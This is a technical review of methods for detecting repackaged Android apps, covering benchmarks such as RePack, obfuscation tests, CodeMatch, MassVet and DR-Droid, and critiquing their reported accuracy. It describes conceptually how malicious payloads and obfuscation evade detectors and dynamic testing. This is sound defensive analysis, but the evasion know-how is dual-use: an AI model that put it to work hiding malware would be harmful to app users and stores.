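The researchers examined 30 revmob samples that the method had missed, and all of them loaded a native code file called `libgame.so`. This file differed between each original and its copy, but the method doesn't record sensitive calls made from native code. The researchers said harmful changes might be hidden there, but they didn't establish what the altered files did.

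### What a test run doesn't reach

A testing tool records only what happens during its run. DroidBot may not finish a game's first level in three minutes, and it can't get past a bank's login screen without a customer's password. A payload may also wait for a certain date, a command from a server or evidence that it is running on a real phone. If the payload stays inactive throughout the test, $S_2$ won't include its calls.

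Repeating the test helps only if the payload sometimes runs by chance. If each run has a 30% chance of starting it, the chance that at least one of three runs does so is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. If the payload starts only on a real phone, even a thousand runs on a simulated one won't trigger it. Longer runs also have limited value, because earlier studies found that DroidBot takes less than a minute to reach nearly all the code it will ever reach. That could still leave much of the app untested.

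Incomplete exploration can also cause false alarms. For example, an app may read the user's contacts only from a rarely used menu. If DroidBot opens that menu in the copy but not in the original, the copy appears to have gained a sensitive call. In a preliminary check, da Costa and colleagues combined three runs of an original and found that no later run added a new call. This suggests that such false alarms are uncommon with DroidBot, but it doesn't show how much of the app all the runs missed.

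One possible remedy is to force the app down paths that a normal run wouldn't take. *Resilient and Scalable Cloned App Detection using Forced Execution and Compression Trees* describes a system that does this to characterise apps' code, even when it is heavily obfuscated. If a payload checks the date before running, for example, forced execution can run it whatever the date is. But it can't supply a payload that the app would have downloaded from a server.

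### Harm through calls the original already makes

*Scaling Up* concludes that neither a newer testing tool nor a longer run would help with the gappusin copies, because they used no new sensitive functions. The more an original app is allowed to do, the more a payload can do without adding anything to $S_2\setminus S_1$. A payload that sends messages to a premium-rate number stands out in a torch app, but in a messaging app it can use the same function as the original.

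A new sensitive call may also be harmless. The functions most commonly added across the two sets of copies read the type of mobile network, the operator's name and the state of the SIM card. Malware can use this information to identify a phone or its owner's country, but an ordinary advertising kit might request it too.

Recording more detail about each call would catch some of the missed cases. Jamrozik and colleagues' system can record which user action led to a call, so it could distinguish a message sent after someone taps "Send" from one sent when the phone starts. Le and colleagues extended the method to check the values passed to a function, which could reveal an unfamiliar phone number. Da Costa and colleagues recommend monitoring network traffic and native code as well.

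These details also vary in normal use. People send messages to new numbers, and an unaltered app may fetch different advertisements each time it runs. For gappusin, an analyst would have to decide whether a new download address belonged to the original app's advertising network or to someone who had replaced that network.

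## How well do the detectors do under obfuscation and independent testing?

Researchers who build a detector usually also choose the test apps and decide which are copies. Outsiders can rarely check the result. Of the 57 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only seven came with a tool that others could use. Four released labelled pairs of apps, and another five released the apps they had searched but did not label the copies. Nine compared their results with another approach, most often Androguard.

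Most of the approaches (42 of 57) calculate similarity scores. Of the other 15, five train a classifier on labelled examples, five monitor apps as they run or install, and four use clustering. The last, AndroidSOO, looks at the order of the text strings in `classes.dex`, on the theory that repackaging leaves traces there. The test collections ranged from under 100 apps in three papers to over a million in five.

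### Why private results say little

Suppose a detector catches every repackaged copy except those whose code the repackager obfuscated. Its recall is 95% on a collection where 5% of the copies are obfuscated, and 60% on one where 40% are. A reader who can't see either collection therefore can't tell whether a tool with 95% recall is better than a rival with 60%.

Labelling causes another problem. When researchers have no independent list of copies, they typically run their tool and check a sample of the flagged apps by hand. Chen, Liu and Zhang found no mistakes among 359 flagged apps this way. Such a check estimates precision but not recall, since nobody examines the apps the tool passed over. The person checking also knows what the tool decided and usually wants it to be right.

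A public set of labelled pairs removes some of these problems, because everyone can run their tools on the same apps. Li and colleagues built RePack for this purpose.

### How RePack was built

The pairs came from AndroZoo, whose apps came from 13 markets and other sources. The pairs kept from each cluster of similar apps had different signing certificates and a code similarity of at least 80%.

RePack labels the app with the earlier DEX file timestamp in each pair as the original and the other as the copy. A repackager can change this timestamp, and an apparent original may be a copy of an older app. These errors don't affect whether a tool recognises that two apps are related, but they matter to anyone who uses RePack to study what repackagers add.

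The result was 15,297 copies of 2,776 originals, an average of 5.5 copies each. Three originals, all from Google Play, had more than 100 copies with different signing certificates, and one had 176. Li and colleagues take these certificates to represent different attackers, but some may belong to developers who copied nothing. Glanz, Amann and colleagues (2017), in *CodeMatch*, point out that apps made with the same app-building service share most of their code although nobody has unpacked anyone else's app. They filter such apps out, but Li and colleagues describe no such filter. RePack also leaves library code in the comparison, so two unrelated games built on the same engine could count as an original and its copy.

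To check the benchmark, Li and colleagues picked 100 pairs at random, installed the two apps of each pair on identical simulated phones, and used them. The apps had the same screens or a similar layout in 89 pairs, but in the other 11 the screens differed too much to confirm the match. They still conclude that all 100 are true pairs, because the apps share so much code. This seems to conflict with their criteria for the check, which included a similar look.

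It is safer to treat about 89% of RePack as confirmed, with sampling error putting the range at roughly 81% to 94%. If the other 11% were all mistakes, RePack would contain about 1,700 false pairs. The true number is probably lower, because the two apps in a real repackaged pair can also look different if the repackager replaced a game's artwork.

The check also found copies that the piggybacking study's filters would have excluded. In four of the five pairs that Li and colleagues detail, the copy had a new package name, app name and icon. One of these copies shared 90.5% of its code with the original but only 35.7% of its resources.

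### Three tools on the same pairs

Li and colleagues then tried to run other researchers' tools on RePack. Even the seven available ones were not all usable. CLANdroid and CodeMatch first had to process a whole collection of apps, and RepDroid needed a complicated setup. FSquaDRA2 seemed too similar to FSquaDRA to be worth running separately. That left three, which they compared at a threshold of 80%:

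| Tool | What it compares | Median score | Recall at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimiDroid | Exact code of methods | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Androguard | Approximate code of methods | 99% | 86% |
| FSquaDRA | Files in the APK | 30% | 11% |

The recall figures for Androguard and FSquaDRA cover only the 8,078 pairs that all three tools processed, just over half of the benchmark. SimiDroid processed 11,255 pairs and scored only seven of them below 80%. But it failed on the remaining 4,042, and counting those as misses would cut its recall to about 74%. An app store would need a way to handle apps that crash its detector, especially since some malware authors deliberately include code that breaks analysis tools.

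The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because every pair in RePack is supposed to be a copy.

### A benchmark that favours code comparison

Li, Bissyandé and Klein wrote SimiDroid and also selected the benchmark pairs, using a procedure that compares methods in much the same way but approximates their contents to run faster. SimiDroid's near-perfect recall shows that this approximation worked, but not how many repackaged apps SimiDroid would miss, because copies that scored below 80% never entered the benchmark.

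The method used to build a benchmark can determine which tool scores higher on it. Suppose there are 1,000 repackaged apps. A tool that compares code catches 700 of them, and a tool that compares files catches 600, including 400 that the code tool also catches. The true recall is 70% for the code tool and 60% for the file tool. If researchers build the benchmark by comparing code, it will contain only the 700 apps that the code tool catches, so the code tool will score 100% and the file tool 57% (400 of 700). If they build it by comparing files, the file tool will score 100% and the code tool 67% (400 of 600).

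Li and colleagues acknowledge that using their methods to select pairs may disadvantage other kinds of detector. They attribute FSquaDRA's low recall to repackagers changing many resource files. This is plausible, since 91% of the copies in the piggybacking study had added resource files.

The threshold also helps explain FSquaDRA's 11%. Two apps that share 80% of their methods don't necessarily share 80% of their files, so the same threshold can be stricter for one tool than for the other. FSquaDRA's median score was 30%, so a threshold of 30% would have caught about half the pairs. Gadyatskaya and colleagues had already found that such thresholds were too high, and Li and colleagues didn't include their improved tool, FSquaDRA2. The 11% is therefore a fair result for the original FSquaDRA at a strict threshold, but it doesn't show how well file comparison can work.

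RePack has a more serious gap on obfuscation. Its score counts a method as unchanged only if its name, data types and contents all match. If a repackager renames 300 of an original's 1,000 methods without changing what they do, the comparison treats them as 300 deleted methods and 300 new ones. The score is then 70%, and RePack excludes the pair. The 86% and near-100% figures therefore describe copies whose code the repackager hardly disguised.

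This gap also limits detectors that don't compare pairs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise repackaged apps from symptoms such as unusual permission requests, or a first screen whose name doesn't fit the app's package name. It had an F1 of 81% and didn't need the original app, which helps a store whose catalogue may not include it. But its training examples were still pairs found by comparing the apps' methods.

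### Obfuscating apps on purpose

Original developers do much of the obfuscation themselves. Glanz and colleagues found that 60% of the Google Play apps they examined were at least partly obfuscated and that at least 20% used more advanced techniques. Zhang, Breitinger and colleagues (2021) cite a study of over 1.7 million apps that found about 25% were obfuscated, or 50% among apps with more than 10 million downloads. A repackaged copy inherits this obfuscation, so the obfuscation doesn't make the two apps look different. Detection becomes harder when the repackager transforms the code again. According to *Resilient and Scalable Cloned App Detection using Forced Execution and Compression Trees*, most work on detecting clones did not consider how obfuscation would affect the results.

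Researchers can run a controlled test without finding real examples by obfuscating an app with a known technique and running the detector on the original and obfuscated versions. The two versions are known to be related, so a low similarity score is a mistake.

*A Framework for Evaluating Mobile App Repackaging Detection Algorithms* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) automated this process. Its system converts an app's DEX bytecode into ordinary Java bytecode, applies obfuscators from an existing collection called SandMark, and converts the result back. The *broadness* test applies one obfuscator at a time to find out which kind of change a detector can't handle, and the *depth* test applies several in a row, as a determined repackager might.

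Of SandMark's 39 obfuscators, 36 worked with the system, and each produced 20 altered apps, 720 in all. The other three, which change how a program uses arrays, failed because DEX bytecode doesn't always make clear what type of data an array holds. Huang and colleagues also ran apps through the conversion without obfuscation, which is a useful control because translating code between formats can itself change the code slightly.

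They tried the system on Androguard, the only detector whose source code was public at the time. Changes to a method's control flow lowered the similarity score more than changes to how it handles data. Every combination of changes in the depth test reduced the score to a low level. Androguard's 86% recall on RePack therefore depends on repackagers not obfuscating their apps in this way.

The test could understate or overstate a detector's resistance to obfuscation. Huang and colleagues counted an obfuscation as successful if the process finished without crashing, so some of the altered apps may not have run and would have been useless to a repackager. SandMark also predates Android malware and lacks some of the techniques that commercial Android obfuscators use, so a detector that passed could still fail against newer tools.

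Li and colleagues report that researchers now regularly use the framework to test new detectors. The four people who built it also designed ViewDroid, with a fifth colleague, in response to weaknesses they had measured. ViewDroid withstood most of the code obfuscation techniques they tried on it, but the same group chose both the defence and the kind of attack.

Which changes do the most damage depends on what a fingerprint keeps. The table combines the assessments by Huang and colleagues and by Glanz and colleagues:

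| What the tool compares | Example | Changes that lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Opcodes in their original order | DroidMOSS | Added or rearranged code, different advertising kits |
| Short runs of opcodes | Juxtapp | Instructions inserted within methods |
| Dependences between statements | DNADroid | Changes to how values pass through a method |
| Control flow of methods | Androguard | Changes to branches and loops |
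| Files | FSquaDRA | Added or altered resource files |
| Routes between screens | ViewDroid | Added screens, including those in new libraries |

No fingerprint in the table catches everything the others do, which is a good reason to use several together. A repackager can change only the code or only the images, but evading every comparison at once takes more work and risks breaking the app.

A detector can also compare what the code computes. Guan, Huang and colleagues describe RepDetector in *Semantics-based Repackaging Detection for Mobile Apps*. It extracts the relationship between the inputs and outputs of an app's core functions. Two functions that turn the same inputs into the same outputs should match even if their instructions are quite different. The obfuscator has to preserve this relationship, or the app will stop working properly.

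### How CodeMatch ignores disguises

CodeMatch takes a simpler route, which is to remove from the code everything that an obfuscator can easily change. It works in five steps:

1. Discard apps that come from known app-building services.
2. Remove library code with a companion tool, LibDetect, and discard apps with less than about 300 lines of their own code.
3. Rewrite each remaining method in a much simpler form.
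4. Sort the fields, methods and classes, mostly by size, so that their original order doesn't matter.
5. Apply fuzzy hashing to the result, and report apps by different developers if their hashes are at least 30% similar.

The third step matters most. CodeMatch drops the names that the developer chose and replaces each app class that a method uses with the standard Android classes from which that class derives. An obfuscator can rename the app's own classes but not Android's, because the phone has to look them up by name. CodeMatch also merges similar instructions. For example, tests for "not equal" and "greater or equal" both become `if`, and loading any fixed number becomes `const`.

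Merging instructions makes the fingerprint more stable but less distinctive. For example, a method that returns 0 and one that returns −1 may look identical. LibDetect, the tool by Glanz and colleagues, therefore uses five levels of simplification to look for library code. It starts with the exact bytecode and moves to a simpler version only if it finds no match.

The test of these simplified forms used 193 apps with known libraries, obfuscated with the commercial tool DexGuard. When DexGuard only renamed code, LibDetect correctly classified over 95% of methods as library code or not. When DexGuard also optimised the code and encrypted text, LibDetect still classified over 70% correctly. Removing names and app-specific types was enough to find more than 95% of the matches, and the more drastic simplifications added only a few.

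These results leave out methods with fewer than ten instructions, about 26% of the total, because renaming makes such short methods impossible to tell apart. They also cover individual library methods, so they don't directly show what share of repackaged apps CodeMatch would catch after the same obfuscation. Such figures may vary widely. *Libra*, another library detector that uses fuzzy hashing, had an F1 of 88% on ordinary apps and between 50% and 87% on obfuscated ones.

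Neither CodeMatch nor LibDetect can handle code that an obfuscator has hidden, for instance by encrypting it until the app runs. Glanz and colleagues say that developers rarely use such protection because it slows the app down and takes expertise to apply. A malware author might have more reason to use it despite these drawbacks.

### Testing five detectors on 1,000 pairs

Glanz and colleagues describe their next experiment as the first quantitative comparison of the available repackaging detectors. Two years later, Zhan, Zhang and Tang published another comparison, *A Comparative Study of Android Repackaged Apps Detection Techniques* (2019).

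Glanz and colleagues used Google Play descriptions to find pairs of apps because they reasoned that a repackager wants to attract the original's users and will probably describe the copy in similar words. They randomly chose 1,000 pairs by different developers whose descriptions were at least 90% similar. One of the researchers then ran both apps in each pair, compared their screens and features, and read the code if still in doubt. Of the 1,000 pairs, 377 were repackaged and 623 were merely similar products.

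This design avoids RePack's circularity because neither code nor files determined which pairs entered the test. It also includes pairs that aren't repackaged, so it can reveal false alarms. It would miss copies with rewritten or translated descriptions, but that wouldn't obviously favour one kind of fingerprint.

CodeMatch with LibDetect had the best recall and F1 of the combinations tested, ahead of FSquaDRA, ViewDroid, DroidMOSS and the centroid method of Chen, Liu and Zhang. Glanz and colleagues report that CodeMatch found up to 50% more obfuscated and repackaged apps than the others. Part of the improvement came from better library removal. In a separate test on 1,000 apps, LibDetect found 87.2% of library code, compared with 9.3% for a list of library names and 11.5% for LibRadar, another library detector. LibDetect's precision was 80.2%, lower than the other two methods, which both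 exceeded 99%. Combining LibDetect with the older repackaging detectors raised their average precision to 86%.

The ranking is less certain than these results suggest. The code for DroidMOSS and the centroid method wasn't available, so Glanz and colleagues rewrote both from the published descriptions, and any mistakes in the rewriting would count against the older tools. They also counted a pair as missed if a detector couldn't process it. This lowered ViewDroid's score, because it needs apps with more than three screens and 44.3% of a random sample of apps had fewer than three. But before the test, they removed apps with very little code of their own, which CodeMatch can't process. This was reasonable, since it's almost impossible to decide whether two simple wallpaper apps are copies, but the rules suited CodeMatch better than ViewDroid.

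The same team also chose the 30% threshold because it gave the best F1 in a run on 1,000 apps. If those apps overlapped with the test pairs, the published result would be somewhat too high.

Glanz and colleagues then ran CodeMatch on 46,537 apps from five stores and classified 7,291, or 15.7%, as repackaged. The share was 19.8% on Google Play and 2.4% on Freewarelovers. PiggyApp had found 1.0% in Google's market in 2011, though it looked only for copies with added code. CodeMatch may have caught many obfuscated copies that older tools missed, but false alarms could also explain part of the gap. After filtering, about 40,000 apps remained, forming about 800 million pairs. If CodeMatch wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would report about 800 false pairs. A test in which 38% of the pairs are repackaged is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

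### Does RePack's age matter?

Every app in RePack dates from 2018 or earlier, but researchers still use it. *Scaling Up*, for instance, took most of its initial pairs from RePack and found a weakness in sandbox mining that had not shown up in the earlier, smaller test.

The age of the apps probably makes little difference when matching a lightly edited copy to its original. Google's newer build tools transform code much more heavily, but the copy contains the same changes as the original. The detectors' crashes could be a bigger problem, because a detector written for the apps of 2015 may not be able to read current ones.

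RePack's age matters more for conclusions about what repackagers do, because the collection can't show how they now disguise code, which malware they add, or how they deal with newer protections. *InstruMate* (2026) tested how well apps resist repackaging and found that 65% were still open to code tampering even by fairly sophisticated methods. Another 11% actively resisted by warning the user or shutting down. Repackaging is still practical, but copies of the apps that resist would need changes that may be rare in a collection as old as RePack.

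Recent work on obfuscation has mostly tested library detectors rather than repackaging detectors. Fan and colleagues tested them on apps processed with R8, and *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Android Third-Party Library Detection Tools* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines them under advanced obfuscation. These studies are relevant to repackaging detectors that remove libraries first, although a detector that misses a library may still find the copied app.

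Repeating RePack's procedure on apps from 2026 would add newer malware but still miss the disguised copies. A better replacement would choose candidate pairs using several independent signs, such as descriptions, icons and code, and have people check each pair without knowing which sign led to its selection. It would also need many similar but unrelated apps to measure how often detectors raise false alarms.

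## How is a malicious copy told from a harmless one, and from the original?

A high similarity score is evidence that two apps share an origin, but it doesn't show whether either is harmful or which came first.

Gonzalez, Stakhanova and Ghorbani, in *Measuring code reuse in Android apps*, questioned treating reused code as a warning sign. They disassembled more than 60,000 apps from ten markets and several research collections, and hashed the opcodes of each method to find code that many apps share. About half of all the code was common, and legitimate apps reused more of it than malicious ones did. They also compiled a "Hello World" app, which only displays a greeting, with the default settings. It had 8,095 methods, most of them standard library code, and a similarity tool reported that it closely resembled the malware Zitmo.

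Removing libraries would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't separate a trojan from a translation if both are real copies of the same game.

### Most malware can be repackaged while most copies are harmless

The often-quoted figure that 86% of early Android malware was repackaged can give the impression that a repackaged app is probably malware. That doesn't follow. Here is an invented store with 50,000 apps:

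| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaged | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Not repackaged | 20 | 47,980 | 48,000 |
| Total | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

In this store, 80% of the malware is repackaged, but only 4% of the repackaged apps are malware. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from the proportions:

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{repackaged})=\frac{P(\text{repackaged}\mid\text{malicious})\,P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{repackaged})}=\frac{0.8\times 0.002}{0.04}=0.04$$

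A tool that found every copy and nothing else would flag 2,000 apps. If the store treated every flagged app as malware, it would be wrong 96% of the time and would still miss the 20 malicious apps that aren't copies. The search is still useful because a repackaged app in this store is about 96 times as likely to be malicious as any other app, so a store with limited time should examine the copies first.

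The share of copies that are malicious varies widely between collections. Of the copies that Wu Zhou's PiggyApp found in 2011, 2.4% contained a known malicious payload. In the 4,076 pairs that *Scaling Up* tested, 71% of the copies counted as malicious. Adware probably accounts for much of the gap, because antivirus products often flag it, while Zhou counted it separately as added advertising.

RePack falls in between. Li and colleagues ran its copies through AVClass, a tool that turns the differing labels of antivirus products into a single family name. The tool assigned 5,960 of the 15,297 copies (39%) to 45 malware or adware families. The other 9,337 may also include malware, because antivirus products can miss it or give it only a generic label. None of these collections is a random sample of current apps, so a store couldn't use their figures in the formula.

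### Which app is the original?

A difference between two apps is hard to interpret without knowing which came first. If one version of a game contains an advertising kit and the other doesn't, a repackager either added the kit or removed it to make an ad-free version.

RePack treats the app with the earlier DEX timestamp as the original, although a repackager can change this date. Some build tools also write a fixed placeholder instead of the compile date. The date a store first listed an app is harder to forge, but it depends on which stores the researchers monitored, and a copy may reach one of those stores before the original does.

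Another clue, though an imperfect one, is the market where an app appears. An app on Google Play seems more likely to be the original than one on a small third-party site, but a quarter of the copies that PiggyApp found in Google's official market were based on apps from elsewhere. In those cases, a store that always treated the version in Google's market as the original would have blamed the wrong developer.

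The signing certificates show that the two apps were signed with different keys, but not which key belongs to the original developer. The signer's other apps can help identify it. A key used to sign ten years of updates to one game probably belongs to the game's developer, while a key used to sign dozens of unrelated games with the same added code probably belongs to a repackager. But a new developer has no such history, and neither does a repackager who generates a new key for each copy. The new registration system should make this evidence stronger where it applies, because it links keys to people.

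All these clues depend on one app in the pair being the original, which may not be the case. Li and colleagues point out that people also repackage copies. Suppose a developer publishes game A, a repackager adds a payload and releases B, and someone else changes the advertisements in B and releases C. If a collection contains only B and C, the timestamp rule labels B the original. Sandbox mining, which looks for sensitive calls that the copy makes and the original doesn't, would then miss the payload in C because B's payload makes the same calls. Two apps can also be separate copies of a third that is missing from the collection.

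Developers can prepare for such disputes by hiding a *watermark* in the app before they publish it, a piece of information they can later extract to prove where the code came from. AppInk and DroidMarking, two of the systems Li and colleagues reviewed, work this way. This method works only for apps whose developers added a watermark, and a repackager who finds the watermark may be able to remove it.

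### MassVet: inspecting the difference

*Finding Unknown Malice in 10 Seconds* (Chen, 2015) presents MassVet, a system that detects malware by comparing apps with each other. Malware authors tend to attach a payload to a popular app, so the payload stands out when MassVet compares the copy with other versions of that app. They also tend to attach the same payload to many different apps, so it turns up in apps that should have nothing in common. This method doesn't require information about which app came first or what the malware looks like.

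When a developer submits an app to a store, MassVet checks it as follows:

1. It reduces the structure of the app's screens to a numerical summary, and does the same for the control flow of each method. These are centroids like the ones that Chen, Liu and Zhang used to compare methods.
2. It searches the store's existing apps for any with similar screens. Because the summaries are numbers, the program can keep them in order and look only at near neighbours.
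3. If it finds a match from a different developer, it compares the methods of the two apps and keeps the ones that differ.
4. It searches separately for methods that the new app shares with apps whose screens are unrelated.
5. It discards public libraries and other code that the apps have legitimate reasons to share, and treats what is left as suspicious.

Suppose someone submits a copy of a torch app with added code that sends text messages. If the store has the original app, the comparison in step 3 isolates the added code. If the store doesn't have the original, step 4 may still find the same code in a recipe app and a racing game by other developers. The match doesn't come from a common library, so the code needs a closer look.

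Step 4 is meant to catch copies when the original is missing, which most similarity tools can't do. It should often work, because repackagers reuse so much code. The first copy with a new payload would still pass if the store had neither the original nor another app with that payload.

Chen's team ran MassVet on nearly 1.2 million apps from 33 markets, a collection about the size of Google Play at the time. Each app took less than 10 seconds, so a store with 3,000 uploads a day could check them one after another in under eight and a half hours. MassVet flagged more than 100,000 apps as malicious, including over 20 that were probably *zero-day* malware, which security companies didn't yet know about. It caught more malware than any of the 54 antivirus products on VirusTotal.

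The paper describes MassVet's false detection rate as low, but even a low rate produces many mistakes at this scale. If MassVet wrongly flagged 1% of 1.1 million harmless apps, it would raise 11,000 false alarms. Nobody had a complete list of the malware in the 33 markets, so comparing MassVet's coverage with that of antivirus products can't show how much malware they all missed.

Step 5 is probably the weak point, because the system has to decide which differences are harmless. A filter that discards common libraries by name can also discard a malicious edit inside one. Advertising kits are common libraries, and so is the game engine in which many repackagers place their hooks. In the gappusin copies that sandbox mining missed, the repackager made a small change to the advertising code. Comparing methods would isolate that change, but a filter that ignored advertising code would discard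 it.

### DR-Droid: judging each part separately

MassVet needs a large collection of apps for comparison, while DR-Droid needs only the suspect app and a trained classifier. Tian, Yao and colleagues argue in *Analysis of Code Heterogeneity for High-Precision Classification of Repackaged Malware* that ordinary malware classifiers miss repackaged apps because the harmless code dilutes the signs of the harmful code. An app that reads the phone's identity number and has two buttons looks suspicious. If a repackager puts the code that reads the number into a music player with dozens of buttons, the totals for the whole app look normal.

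DR-Droid therefore splits the app into regions and judges each one separately. It builds a graph whose nodes are classes, which are units of Java code that group related methods and data. An edge joins two classes if one calls a method in the other, uses a variable the other defines, or explicitly starts the other as a screen or background service. A region consists of a class and every other class that can be reached from it by following edges in either direction.

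For each region, DR-Droid counts features of three kinds: functions that respond to the user, such as taps on a button; sensitive functions, such as those that read the phone's identity number; and uses of permissions. It also calculates a *coverage rate*, the share of a region's methods that the user-interaction functions call directly:

$$\text{coverage rate}=\frac{\text{methods called directly by user-interaction functions}}{\text{all methods in the region}}$$

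If a region has seven methods, and two of them respond to taps and directly call four of the others, its coverage rate is 4/7, or 57%. A payload that runs in the background should have a rate close to zero. The measure reflects the idea that malware tends to use sensitive functions without user action.

A classifier then labels each region as harmless or malicious. Tian and colleagues trained it on 3,325 apps that had only one region each, so the app's label was also the region's label. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 97.3% of the time on these single-region apps. For an app with several regions, the malware score is the share of regions labeled malicious. An app with both kinds of region is suspected of being repackaged.

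One DroidKungFu sample shows why splitting an app into regions helps. The region with the original app's code had 16 functions that responded to taps and none of the listed sensitive features. The other region contained 13 classes with names beginning `com.google.ssearch`, read the phone's identity number, and requested access to the system logs. DR-Droid labelled the first region harmless and the second malicious. The same type of classifier labelled the app harmless when given the same features for the whole app.

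### What DR-Droid's error rates mean

The headline results are that DR-Droid misses 0.35% of repackaged malware and wrongly flags 2.97% of harmless apps, in an evaluation with 7,542 apps. Both rates come from much smaller groups. The 7,542 includes the 3,325 training apps, 1,617 popular apps from Google Play, and 1,979 new apps for which nobody knew the right answers. That leaves 621 samples of repackaged malware from three families:

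| Family | Samples | Missed by DR-Droid |
|---|---|---|
| Geinimi | 62 | 0 |
| DroidKungFu | 374 | 4 |
| AnserverBot | 185 | 0 |

DR-Droid missed 4 of the 621 samples, or 0.64%. The 0.35% is the average of the three families' rates, which gives Geinimi's 62 samples as much weight as DroidKungFu's 374. Tian and colleagues also report a thirtyfold improvement over classifying whole apps, but their figures for that older approach are inconsistent. They say it missed 12 DroidKungFu samples but give the rate as 9.89%, which would be 37 samples. The older approach therefore missed either 27 or 52 of the 621, so DR-Droid still made a large improvement, of roughly seven or thirteen times.

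Of the 1,617 popular apps, 158 had at least two large regions, and VirusTotal reported nothing in 135 of those. DR-Droid flagged four of the 135, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. With so few apps, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The researchers had also excluded an aggressive advertising kit called Adlantis, and the rate rose to 5.18% when they included it.

A detector's precision also depends on how common malicious apps are among the apps it checks. In the invented store with 50,000 apps, a detector that caught all 100 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 2.96% of the others would raise about 1,477 false alarms, for a precision of 6%. If the store first used a similarity tool to find the 2,000 copies and ran the detector only on those, it would get 80 correct alarms and about 57 false ones, for a precision of 58%. This two-step method would work less well in practice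 if harmless copies contain more aggressive advertising kits than popular apps do, which seems likely.

A more basic limitation is that DR-Droid assumes the payload has no connection to the original app. Tian and colleagues say that this held for all the repackaged malware in the existing dataset, and that payloads integrated into the app are out of scope. Later evidence suggests that connections are common. In the piggybacking study's detailed test, about two thirds of the copies had an inserted call from the original code to the payload. A single call creates an edge that merges the two regions. DR-Droid may miss some of these calls and keep the regions separate by luck, but more accurate analysis would then make it fail more often. Hirudo's altered banking app, where one inserted line starts the added components, is an example of a copy that would end up as one region.

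Newer classifiers are designed to avoid the split. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one of them, Partdroid, in *A Detection Method for Android Repackaged Malware Based on Sensitive Component Function Call Graph*. It analyzes how sensitive functions connect to the points where an app can start and to the functions that respond to the user. It also estimates each sensitive function's importance from its position in the call graph. This can make a payload detectable even if it is joined to the rest of the app. Partdroid had an F1 of 91.34% with a random forest and found three suspicious apps among 2,000 chosen at random from Google Play.

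### Traces of rebuilding

Repackagers often rebuild an APK with different tools from the developer's. Those tools can leave traces even if the edit itself looks harmless.

AndroidSOO, whose designers include Gonzalez, Stakhanova and Ghorbani, looks for one such trace in the *string offset order* (SOO) of a DEX file. The file lists the app's text strings alphabetically, and each entry gives the *offset*, or position in the file, where the text is stored. A developer's compiler normally stores the texts in the same order as the list, so the offsets rise, for example 500, 512, 530. Some rebuilding tools store the texts in a different order. The app still works, but the offsets may then run 530, 500, 512.

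The manifest can contain similar evidence. Slides from the security conference HITCON list the programs that produce an app's compiled manifest. According to the slides, ordinary developers use one of these programs. The others include Apktool and various Python scripts, and people use almost all of them to modify an app after compiling it.

Checking for traces is fast and doesn't require the original. When both apps are available, it can also help identify the copy, which is more likely to be the rebuilt one. But a trace shows only that someone rebuilt the app, possibly its own developer. For instance, a developer might use a security product that adds protection to a finished APK. A trace also can't distinguish a copy with a trojan added from one that was only translated, since the same tool may have produced both. And the trace disappears if a repackager switches to a tool that writes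 the file in the normal order, or if the original tool's maintainers change how it works.

### Classifiers for repackaging itself

A classifier can combine such traces with other symptoms. The baseline classifier for RePack uses system events, sensitive functions, permissions and mismatched names, and had an F1 of 81%. Scores close to 100% are common in this field, but Li and colleagues regarded theirs as the first such result that other researchers could easily reproduce.

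A more recent classifier needs only 20 features, including string offset order, and had an F1 of 85.9% on 8,441 apps from RePack. That is only about two percentage points higher than the F1 from flagging every app. Because 6,081 of the apps, or 72%, were repackaged, flagging them all would have given a precision of 72%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 83.7%.

The classifier's reported recall was 98.8%. If the same version achieved both figures, its precision was about 76%, and it also flagged about four in five of the original apps. In a store where 1% of apps are repackaged, nearly 99% of its alarms would then be false. The 81% baseline may be better or worse, because F1 depends on the mix of apps in the test, and the two scores are comparable only if the mix was similar.

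These classifiers also differ from DR-Droid in that they are trained to separate copies from originals, so they may correctly flag a harmless copy, such as a game that someone has only translated.

### Copies that people want

Some cases would remain difficult even with a perfect comparison of the code. Sanamontre (2024) studied 492 apps from ten third-party stores, which offer both modified apps ("mods") and apps they describe as the originals. The stores aren't open about who altered an app or how. Sanamontre sorted the repackaged apps into harmless and malicious ones.

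Several kinds of repackaged copies of *Pokémon Go* appeared within days of the game's launch in 2016. Li and colleagues mention copies with a trojan, copies with adware and copies that let players cheat. The trojan version is malicious by any reasonable definition. The cheating version does what its users want but harms the game's developer and other players. Whether the adware version is malicious depends on how intrusive the advertisements are, what data they collect, and whether anyone told users about them.

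A translated copy, like some that DNADroid found, is usually easier to judge. Its users can see what has changed and may have installed it for that reason. The original app's developer may still object, and a store may remove the copy for infringing copyright without calling it malware.

Advertising is harder to judge, because the same code can be legitimate in one app and not in another. Gonzalez and colleagues note that app owners sometimes repackage their own apps with advertisements or with resource files adapted to a local market. When an outsider does this, the outsider collects the income instead of the owner, although the user may notice no difference. In the simplest case, the outsider only replaces the developer's account number in an advertising kit the app already contains.

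Even researchers who can read the code may treat similar behaviour differently. Tian and colleagues counted their alarms about Adlantis as false, although the kit tried to read private information and involved no user interaction. In the same paper, they list a mortgage calculator among the malicious apps that DR-Droid discovered. Its suspicious region contained another aggressive advertising kit, AppFlood, which read information about the phone and saved it in a temporary file. AppFlood may have been worse in ways that the paper doesn't describe, but the two cases as reported are hard to tell apart, and reclassifying either one would change the measured accuracy. Gonzalez and colleagues also observe that many antivirus products flag apps as unwanted because of the advertising kits they contain, so researchers who take their labels from VirusTotal also adopt those products' policies.

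Consent can even change whether an edit that disables a security check counts as malicious. Many banking apps refuse to run on a phone whose owner has removed Android's built-in restrictions. A hobbyist might remove this check from a banking app to use it on such a phone. Hirudo's operators made a similar edit when they disabled the security checks in a banking app. The hobbyist knows about the change and accepts the risk, while Hirudo's victims think they are installing an update. This difference isn't visible in the edited routine, but an analyst might find evidence of it in the rest of the added code, such as components for remote control, or in how the copy reached the phone.

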